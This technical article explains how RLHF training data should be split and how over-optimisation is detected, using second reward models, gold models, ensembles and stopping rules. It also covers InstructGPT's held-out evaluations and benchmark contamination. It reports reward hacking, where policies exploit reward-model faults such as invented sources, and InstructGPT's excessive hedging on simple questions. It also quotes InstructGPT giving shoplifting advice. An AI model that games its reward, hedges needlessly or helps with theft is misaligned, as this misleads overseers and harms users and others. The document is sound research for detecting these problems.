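Using different prompts for each stage can introduce other differences between the stages. For code repair, Wang and colleagues divided many of the tasks by difficulty. A stronger model tried each task eight times. They used a task for supervised fine-tuning if at least four of the repairs were close enough to the correct one. They kept harder tasks for reinforcement learning if at least one repair had some similarity to the correct one. This is sensible because easy tasks produce good demonstrations and hard ones leave room to improve. But if a model trained this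 way does well, the harder tasks could be as much the reason as the lack of overlap.

The table summarises the trade-off for each pair of stages.

| Stages sharing prompts | Risk of reuse | Risk of separation | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and comparisons | Copied demonstrations make rankings less informative | Fewer demonstrations if prompts are scarce | Lambert and colleagues: unused prompts slightly better, with DPO |
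| SFT and reinforcement learning | Memorised answers leave little to learn | New prompts may be too hard or unlike the SFT data | Zhang and colleagues: limited gains on reused questions, without scores |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Exaggerated scores for memorised answers, and practice on fewer kinds of requests | Misleading scores if the new prompts are of a different kind | *Unpacking DPO and PPO*: 13B reward model worse on other prompts, 70B models able to use them |

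The last row also suggests reusing the reward model's prompts first when there are too few prompts for three separate sets. The policy has never trained on answers to these prompts, unless they were also SFT prompts, so reusing them in PPO avoids most of the memorisation problem. It also means the reward model scores responses to prompts it was trained on. InstructGPT may have done this.

### Checking prompts before reusing them

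A team can check which SFT prompts its model has memorised by sampling several answers to each and measuring how closely they match the demonstration and each other. If the answers vary, the prompt is probably still worth ranking, but if they are nearly identical, labellers should get a different one. Very short answers need a separate check, because a model that labels a tweet "Positive" eight times may have classified it correctly without memorising it.

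*Olmo 3* describes a similar filter for tasks with checkable answers. Before reinforcement learning on the 7B reasoning model, the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and removed the prompt if six or more (over 62.5 per cent) were correct. This removes problems the model has memorised as well as easy ones, neither of which would have taught it much. The filter has to use the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning will start, because earlier checkpoints may have memorised less.

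With a learned reward model, the spread of the eight scores can replace the success rate, and the team can drop prompts with almost no spread. A wide spread is a good sign only if the reward model judges the answers correctly, so people should also rank a sample of the answers, especially for kinds of prompts that were rare in the comparison data.

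## Using a second reward model to detect over-optimisation

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which measures only how well it ranks the kinds of answers that labellers have already seen. PPO trains the policy to produce the answers that the reward model scores highest, and these may include kinds that hardly appear in the comparisons.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the SFT model's answers ends with a list of invented sources, and the reward model scores these answers too highly. A validation set of 10,000 comparisons has 20,000 answers, so about two of them will have such a list. Even if the reward model gets both comparisons wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points. But PPO can make these answers common. With InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, a score 0.18 above the alternatives is enough for a fully optimised policy to write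 them half the time.

Reward models also become less accurate as training improves the answers, because good answers are harder to tell apart. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic collected comparisons from three groups of models, each better than the last. The final reward model, trained on data from all three groups, was 74 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons from the first group, 70 per cent on the second and 67 per cent on the third.

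A reward model that does better on validation tasks does not always produce a better policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on reward models that reason in text before they judge. On validation tasks, these models consistently beat versions that only give a verdict, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers optimised a policy against the reward models.

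### Anthropic's split-half experiment

The most direct check is to have people compare the policy's answers at several points during training, but this is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues tried a cheaper method:

1. They split about 140,000 comparisons into two halves.
2. They trained a separate reward model on each half.
3. They trained policies with PPO against the first reward model.
4. Throughout training, they also scored the policies' answers with the second reward model, which had no influence on the policies.

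The experiments used seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. One set of runs trained every policy against a 52B reward model, and the other trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. Second reward models of all seven sizes scored every policy, giving 49 evaluations per set.

The two reward models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the 52B model. Larger second models also distinguished strong policies from weak ones more clearly, so a team that uses a small second model to save money may fail to detect over-optimisation.

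The 150,000-sample figure is not a general limit. InstructGPT's policies trained for 256,000 episodes, but with a KL coefficient 20 times as large. Bai and colleagues also capped answers at 32 tokens in this experiment, so the policies had little chance to exploit a preference for long answers.

They warn that the test is not conclusive, because both reward models may have the same faults. In their data, for example, the crowdworkers who chose between answers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Both halves of the data probably contain this preference, so both reward models could learn to reward invented links. The policy could then exploit the fault without causing the two scores to diverge.

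### Reading a gap between the scores

Suppose the policy's answers score 2.0 points higher than the SFT model's on the first reward model, but only 1.0 point higher on the second. The logistic function turns these advantages into predicted preferences:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.0}} = 0.88, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.0}} = 0.73$$

The first reward model predicts that people would prefer the policy's answers to the SFT model's 88 per cent of the time, and the second predicts 73 per cent. The gap suggests that the first model overestimates the improvement, but not that the policy has become worse.

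The two models' scores can be compared only if they share a zero and a scale. Bai and colleagues set the zero by subtracting each model's mean score on a held-out set of several thousand samples. Overfitting can also widen the gaps between a model's scores, for example by turning an advantage of 1.0 into 2.0. A team can correct this by rescaling each model's scores to minimise loss on comparisons that neither model trained on.

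An average advantage of 2.0 also doesn't always imply a preference of 88 per cent. If the policy gains 4.0 points on half the prompts and nothing on the rest, the predicted preferences are 98 and 50 per cent, which average 74 per cent. It is safer to convert each prompt's advantage to a preference and then average.

Even a well-calibrated prediction may not match what users prefer. In later runs at Anthropic, the reward model's scores predicted much larger improvements than crowdworkers reported. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy was trained to write one answer at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models they were comparing.

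### A larger "gold" model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one reward model as the truth so that they could measure over-optimisation without paying for human judgements at every step. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6B reward model, and they used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

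The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the divergence of the policy from its starting point. The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient, describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. The gold score peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the peak is at a KL of about 20. If β falls to 0.3, the peak moves to a KL of about 106 and the score there is 73 per cent higher. In the experiments, α barely changed with the size of the proxy but β fell as the proxy grew, so larger reward models could be optimised further before the gold score declined.

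Gao and colleagues also show that some of the gap between two reward models can be harmless. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed around zero. When the policy selects answers with a high proxy score, it selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected quality *X* of an answer with proxy score *s* is then

$$E[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

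where *Z* is the noise. If quality and noise vary equally, a proxy advantage of 2.0 corresponds to a true advantage of 1.0, exactly the gap in the earlier example. But in this model, true quality keeps rising with the proxy's score. A fall therefore needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to answers unlike the proxy's training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better, for example, and continue to reward length long after it stops helping.

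The same calculation shows how a fault shared by both reward models can mislead a team. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, the shared fault has a variance of 0.5, and each model's own errors have a variance of 0.5. If the policy gains 2.0 on the first model, its expected gain is 1.5 on the second but only 1.0 in true quality. The second model therefore predicts a preference rate of 82 per cent, when the correct figure is 73 per cent.

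The gold model in these experiments stands in for people, but its labels are perfectly consistent, and the experiments cannot reveal any faults it learned from human labellers. Gao and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to real training, partly because reward models resemble each other. Their method is best suited to studying how over-optimisation works, but a team checking its own policy can still use a larger reward model as an extra judge, particularly one trained on different data.

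### When to stop

The best time to stop is when the second model's score peaks, not when the two scores first separate. These invented results show the difference:

| Checkpoint | Advantage on first model | Predicted preference | Advantage on second model | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 65% | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 79% | 0.9 | 71% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.0 | 73% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 93% | 0.8 | 69% |

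The gap opens at checkpoint 2, but the policy still improves slightly between checkpoints 2 and 3. Only the drop at checkpoint 4 is a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.5 across 500 prompts, the mean change has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.13. The drop of 0.2 in the table is therefore probably real, but a drop of 0.05 could be noise. Because the peak is visible only afterwards, the team has to save checkpoints and train somewhat past it.

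Training past the peak can waste a lot of computation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run on medical questions that used a checklist of criteria as the reward. A separate gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training reward's own measure climbed to 72 per cent.

Automatic stopping rules have shown some promise. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a statistical measure of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, early stopping worked better than a KL penalty when both used the same standard reward model. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs based on their scores on separate evaluations. In a simulated mix of healthy and over-optimised runs, 98 per cent of the runs it flagged were over-optimised, and it wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones. Stopping every run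 at a fixed point, or when its loss levelled off, either produced far more false alarms or missed many more over-optimised runs. EvalStop has not yet been tested on real training runs.

Limiting KL divergence is simpler than using a second reward model, but each optimisation method needs its own limit. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than choosing the best of *n* answers to achieve a similar improvement, so a limit that suits one method would be badly wrong for the other.

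Another response to a peak is to collect fresh comparisons and continue training. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. Bai and colleagues tested the idea by training one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of their earliest models' answers, and another on an equal number drawn evenly from all three groups of models, including policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model.

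The second model also loses its independence with repeated use. Using its score to choose one checkpoint out of ten selects only weakly for its errors, but a team that compares dozens of runs this way will gradually select for the second model's errors as well as the first's.

### What halving the data costs

Training two reward models on separate halves means that the policy learns from a reward model with half the data. Bai and colleagues fitted this formula to reward models trained on their helpfulness data:

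$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{8\cdot 10^{4}}$$

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons. Halving *D* lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point if the logarithm is natural, or by about half a point if it is base 10. Either way, the reward model would need about 4.4 times as many parameters to recover the lost accuracy.

Splitting a small dataset could do more harm. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a team with 3,000 should not split them. More data also reduced over-optimisation. Training for four epochs gave the same gold score as training for one, while one epoch on four times as much data did substantially better.

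A team can partly avoid this drawback by training the second model on its validation comparisons. InstructGPT's validation set for reward modelling had more than half as many prompts as its training set. Each model could have been validated on the other's training data, and the main reward model would have kept all of its training comparisons.

A team without a large validation set could use the two halves to find the KL divergence at which over-optimisation begins, then train a final reward model on all the preference data and stop PPO at a similar divergence. That limit would probably be cautious, because the final reward model has more training data. But no independent reward model would be left to confirm it, so people would have to check the result.

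### Disjoint data and ensembles

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, used a smaller split-half test to compare two kinds of reward model. They trained two copies of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. For each of 100 prompts, one copy chose the best of up to 256 answers, and both copies scored the choice. With a standard reward model, the gap between the two scores grew as the number of answers increased.

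The gap was much smaller for the compositional models, which use a simple formula to combine a language model's ratings of each answer on 13 qualities, such as relevance and factuality. This is partly because both copies get their ratings from the same language model. If it rates a confident falsehood as factual, both copies will inherit the error. A small gap shows that the result does not depend much on which comparisons the model was trained on, but it does not show that the scores are right.

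Judgements by a separate model, Claude 2, provide better evidence for the compositional models. On Anthropic's data, Claude 2 preferred the answer that a compositional model picked as the best of 16 to a randomly chosen one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a standard model's pick. The compositional and standard models used the same 3B language model.

An ensemble uses several reward models during training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the AlpacaFarm data and used a 7B reward model as the gold judge. They gave all five the same data rather than dividing it among them, because less data would have made each one worse. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the output layer's initial weights and the order of the data.

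They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. If one model scores an answer 3.0 and the other four score it 0.5, while all five score a second answer 0.8, the mean favours the first answer (1.0 against 0.8), but taking the lowest score favours the second (0.8 against 0.5).

| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
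|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first answer has the higher mean because of a single high score, but the second scores higher under both cautious rules. When Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between labellers, best-of-*n* selection over-optimised with the mean but not with the cautious rules. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

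These results are encouraging, but the gold judge was another reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human comparisons and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared several real faults. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles withstand optimisation better when their members come from different pretraining runs than when they differ only in fine-tuning. The same probably applies to a second model used for checking, which is another reason to build it from a different model family.

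An ensemble also does not replace a held-out reward model, because a policy trained against all five members can learn to exploit any error they share. Their agreement is then no longer independent evidence.

### New prompts with the same reward model

Amazon used a different check for Rufus-Air, a model it built by further training the open 106B model GLM-4.5-Air-Base. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2, an open 8B reward model, using 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's public preference data. Every five steps, the same reward model scored the policy's answers to Arena-Hard v2 benchmark prompts, which were not in the training data. Amazon released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

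This check can detect a policy that has learned high-scoring answers to particular training prompts but does no better on new ones. It misses a fault in the reward model, because the policy can exploit the same fault on new prompts. The table shows how each cause of a rising training score would affect the results of three checks on new prompts.

| Cause of the rising score | Same reward model | Second reward model | People |
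|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Answers specific to the training prompts | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| A fault of the first reward model only | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| A fault of both reward models | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |

Chang and colleagues had some independent evidence that the final model was better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. These gains do not depend on Skywork's scores, although the judge could share some of Skywork's preferences. The team had also monitored these prompts during training, so they were not a fully held-out test.

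### Why the most accurate reward model may not train the best policy

Training with a reward model can also go poorly without over-optimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if its scores for the policy's likely answers are too close together.

Suppose two reward models are both perfectly accurate, in that they rank answers A, B, C and D correctly, and the policy almost never writes D. The first scores the answers 2, 1, 0 and −1. The second scores them 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −3, so it barely distinguishes between the answers the policy usually writes. Razin and colleagues measure how spread out a model's scores are by their variance across the policy's answers to a prompt. They show that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to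 the variance raised to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold.

The researchers tested the theory on a 2.8B policy, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. Five trained reward models ranked between 59 and 66 per cent of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers made a sixth by compressing the ground-truth model's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The policy improved much more slowly with this model than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models improved the policy more than the ground truth did.

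After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model, and six models are too few to establish a general rule.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the trained reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner than with the ground truth, and it could eventually fall. In another experiment, an inaccurate public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested. The scores it gave rose the most, but the true reward did not rise with them. High variance makes the policy change quickly, whether or not the changes are improvements, so a team that chooses a reward model for its high variance has more need of a second one to check the results.

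Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model differed between policies. A team should therefore measure spread and accuracy on its own SFT model's answers before PPO begins.

### Predicting over-optimisation before training

Two papers from 2026 try to predict over-optimisation from samples alone. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* compared proxy reward models with a stronger expert model. Proxies that agreed more with the expert on sampled answers were generally more robust to over-optimisation during training. A proxy that learned only the expert's numerical scores, without its written feedback, over-optimised within 200 steps every time, even after the researchers updated it.

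Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict how a change to the reward model will affect the gap between the training reward and a gold reward. Their gold reward was the average of two stronger reward models. They sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored them with the old and new reward models. If the gap between proxy and gold is ρ and the new reward model changes an answer's score by Δ*r*, the predicted change in the average gap is

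$$\Delta\bar\rho \approx \kappa\, E_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(\rho, \Delta r)\big]$$

where the covariance is taken over the answers to each prompt *x*, and κ depends on how far training moves the policy. Suppose two of four answers have a gap of 1 and the other two a gap of −1. If the new reward model lowers the first two scores by 0.5 and raises the others by 0.5, the covariance is −0.5. The policy should shift towards answers that the old reward model had underrated, so the gap should shrink.

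The researchers changed how strongly their reward model rewarded features such as headings, lists and closing summaries, then trained a 1.7B policy against each version. Between steps 20 and 30, the prediction ranked six of these changes almost perfectly by their effect on the gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had reversed to −0.77. The order of the measured gaps also reversed, so a team that relied on a 30-step trial to choose among these changes would have chosen badly. The order did not reverse for three ordinary upgrades, which replaced the reward model with one trained on more data. Such predictions can help a team choose which reward models to try, but the second reward model still has to score the policy throughout the full run.

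## Testing the finished model on unseen users, labellers and tasks

A high reward-model score cannot show that InstructGPT improved on GPT-3, because PPO trained the policy to raise that score. Ouyang and colleagues therefore judged the finished models with human ratings and public benchmarks. They counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, but they had to measure honesty and harmlessness indirectly. Honesty depends on a model's beliefs, which they couldn't observe, so they checked whether its statements were true. For harmlessness, they first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this meant guessing how someone would use it, so they had labellers mark specific faults instead, such as violent content.

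### Prompts from new customers

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. PPO ran 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, so each policy answered every training prompt about eight times. Good answers to those prompts would therefore be weak evidence of how well the policy would answer new ones. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175B SFT model, which Ouyang and colleagues chose as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the models tested.

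GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, then the SFT models, then the PPO models. At 175B, labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons (±3 points) and to the prompted version in 71 per cent (±4 points), so a good prompt can close part of the gap. InstructGPT beat the SFT baseline in 73 per cent of comparisons.

The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its early versions. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These more often look like unfinished documents, such as a numbered list of baby names with the third left blank. The results barely changed, though the larger models trained with the pretraining term did slightly worse.

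Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 fine-tuned on the two collections of public language tasks, 78 per cent of the time for FLAN and 79 per cent for T0. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Testing a model on unseen public tasks is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on prompts from unseen customers.

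Ouyang and colleagues chose their final PPO checkpoints by human ratings, but they do not say whether those ratings used validation or test prompts. If they used test prompts, the reported results are a little too high, though choosing among checkpoints could hardly explain a preference of 85 per cent.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

On closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. These figures combine all three model sizes and cover only about an eighth of the test prompts. They exclude invented facts in answers to open questions, which are harder for labellers to check.

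For open questions, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The table gives automatic scores for the 175B models on this and two other kinds of test. "PPO" is the model trained without the pretraining term.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
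| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy, told to be respectful | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scoring overstated the PPO models' gains in truthfulness. They describe the improvement in human ratings as small but significant, although the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

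A model can also score well on truthfulness by avoiding the question. When the prompt included worked examples and told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 85 per cent of the SFT model's answers were true, but only 21 per cent were both true and informative.

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as toxic when given no instruction, and much more toxic when told to be offensive. One would expect this from a model that has become better at following instructions of any kind.

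CrowS-Pairs tests bias with pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as a name associated with a particular ethnic group. If a model gives both sentences the same probability, the entropy is 1 bit, and a stronger preference for either sentence lowers it. An entropy of 0.36 corresponds to a split of about 93 to 7, and 0.24 to about 96 to 4. By this measure, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it was more biased when told to be respectful. But the measure doesn't depend on which sentence the model prefers, so a consistent preference for the less stereotyped sentence would also count as bias.

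### Labellers who produced no training data

InstructGPT might have learned preferences particular to the 40 or so labellers who produced its training data. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues hired more labellers from the same suppliers. The new labellers produced no training data and did not take the screening test, which had favoured applicants whose judgements matched the researchers'. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did.

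A second experiment tested reward models on unseen labellers. The researchers divided the training labellers into five groups with similar amounts of data, then trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn and using three random seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of unseen labellers with 69.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so their advantage over chance was almost nine-tenths as large for unseen labellers.

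Training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, but this is not necessarily the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. Suppose that on every pair of answers, each labeller independently makes the more popular choice with probability *q*. Two labellers agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.726 when *q* is about 0.84. A reward model that always predicted the more popular choice would then be right 84 per cent of the time. Now suppose instead that labellers all agree on 45 per cent of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would still agree 72.6 per cent of the time overall, but no reward model could be right more often than that. The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 73 and 84 per cent, depending on whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in a few close calls. Finding out would require several labels for each comparison,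 and most of InstructGPT's had only one.

The new labellers agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, more often than the training labellers did. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The new labellers may have seen easier comparisons, such as InstructGPT against GPT-3, where one answer was often clearly better.

### Whose preferences these tests leave out

Both labeller tests measure how well InstructGPT's training carries over to people similar to the labellers who supplied its training data. Among the 19 labellers who answered a demographic survey, the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22 per cent each), followed by American (17 per cent). About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90 per cent had a university degree.

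Adding more labellers from the same pool cannot reveal a preference that most of the pool does not share. Suppose 80 per cent of the pool likes one style of answer and 20 per cent dislikes it. The reward model learns to favour the style, and 80 per cent of new labellers approve of the result, so the test looks like a success even though the model serves the other 20 per cent badly. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the preferences of an affected minority should sometimes count for more than the average.

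The tests also leave out the opinions of the customers who wrote the prompts, the customers' own users, and other people whom the answers might affect. A labeller sees only the text and has to guess what the customer wanted. For most of the project, OpenAI chose customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks. Over 96 per cent of the data was in English.

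The researchers' own preferences shaped the data too, because they wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. If the instructions contain a mistake, new labellers who follow similar ones may repeat it. For example, the researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

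### Different priorities in training and evaluation

Ouyang and colleagues told the labellers producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, because the researchers had not yet decided when a model should refuse a request. For the final evaluations, they reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness are what they "really care about".

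In one example from the InstructGPT paper, the models were asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught. GPT-3 wrote a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT suggested hiding food in clothing and bribing an employee. InstructGPT's answer is better under the training instructions because it does what the user asked, but it should usually rank below a refusal under the evaluation instructions.

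The 85 per cent preference therefore does not measure how well InstructGPT learned its training labels. The change of priorities probably made the test harder, which makes the result somewhat more impressive, but GPT-3 was a weak baseline on harmful requests because it rarely refused them. Comparing InstructGPT with a model trained on labels that followed the evaluation's priorities would have been more informative. The reward model's accuracies of 72.4 and 69.6 per cent come from the training comparisons, so they show how well it predicts helpfulness-first judgements.

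### Losses on public benchmarks

Public benchmarks can reveal abilities that a model loses as it gets better at customers' requests. The table shows scores for the 175B models with worked examples in the prompt. QuAC tests how well a model answers questions in a conversation, and HellaSwag tests how well it chooses the most sensible continuation of a short scene.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
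|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO alone lowered all five benchmark scores, including SQuADv2 by almost 18 points. With the pretraining term, InstructGPT matched or beat GPT-3 on three of the benchmarks and came closer to it on the other two. The researchers chose the term's strength using SQuADv2 and DROP, so the recovery on the three benchmarks they did not use is better evidence that the term works in general.

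The recovery was less complete without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8, the PPO model 13.1 and InstructGPT 15.2. The SFT model already had most of this loss, so a remedy applied during PPO might not reverse it. Some of the loss may also be due to format, because DROP's scoring penalises extra words and a model trained as an assistant may answer in full sentences.

The pretraining term doubled the training time, because Ouyang and colleagues used eight passages of pretraining text for every PPO episode. With four, the model often became worse at predicting pretraining text as PPO went on. Early experiments with 32 gave better human ratings but took several times as long. The term also gave less protection as PPO continued. When they trained the 1.3B model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended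 slightly below.

### Why the results do not support a particular stage split

None of these results shows that InstructGPT benefited from how its prompts were split among the three stages. Ouyang and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the pretraining term, the length of PPO training, the starting model, the learning rate and the batch size, but report no run that moved prompts from one stage to another. They also left open whether more unique prompts would make longer PPO training worthwhile.

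InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85 per cent of the time on prompts from held-out customers, so its advantage extends to people whose prompts it never trained on. This result does not show whether using different prompts in each training stage helped, because a version that reused the same prompts in every stage might have done as well.

### Removing test questions from the training data

Splitting prompts by customer does not keep public benchmark questions out of the training data, because any customer can submit one as a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues describe no check for this. Such a check matters more for later projects that use dozens of public datasets, which may contain test questions or close copies of them.

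For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues looked for overlap between test questions and training prompts by comparing sequences of eight tokens. A token in a test question counts as matched if it belongs to an eight-token sequence that also appears in a training prompt. If one training prompt matches more than half of a question's tokens, the two count as overlapping. If someone copies a 30-token maths problem and changes only the number at token 15, the 14 tokens before it and the 15 after it still match, so this method finds the copy, while a search for identical text would miss it. Neither would find a thorough paraphrase. The researchers also tried comparing texts by meaning, but found it hard to tell paraphrases from questions merely on the same subject.

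They considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2 per cent of any benchmark's questions. For TruthfulQA, that means at least 17 of its 817 questions. The limit applies to each dataset separately, so several datasets just below it could together overlap with a larger share of a benchmark.

The cleaning removed 11.3 per cent of NuminaMath-TIR, a maths dataset that overlapped with the MATH benchmark, and 5.4 per cent of a set of WildChat conversations that overlapped with safety tests. These are shares of the training data rather than the benchmarks, so they do not measure how much contamination would have raised the scores. Average performance fell slightly after several rounds of cleaning, so some of the earlier performance may have come from leaked questions, although the cleaning also removed some useful training examples.

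### Benchmark prompts in preference data

Comparisons can leak benchmark answers into training as easily as demonstrations can, and a team that checks only its demonstrations would miss this. If a labeller or an AI judge marks the correct answer to a test question as the better one, DPO directly raises that answer's probability relative to the wrong one. A reward model trained on the same comparison may learn to score the correct answer highly, and PPO can then train the policy to produce it.

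Lambert and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public collection, only for preference training, and list it among the datasets they modified because of contamination. They kept 41,635 of its roughly 64,000 prompts, but contamination doesn't account for all the removals, because they also removed a part with doubtful legal origins. NuminaMath-TIR supplied prompts for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so its leaked test questions could have entered both stages without the cleaning.

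Less direct evidence from 2025 concerns the benchmarks used to test reward models. Malik and colleagues compared eight earlier reward-model tests and found that only one used new prompts. Many reused prompts from benchmarks for finished language models. This can make a reward-model test seem to predict the finished model's performance better than it does, because both scores partly depend on the same questions. Malik and colleagues drew about 70 per cent of the prompts in their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, from previously unreleased requests by real users, and used Tülu 3's tools to check for overlap with 20 common benchmarks.

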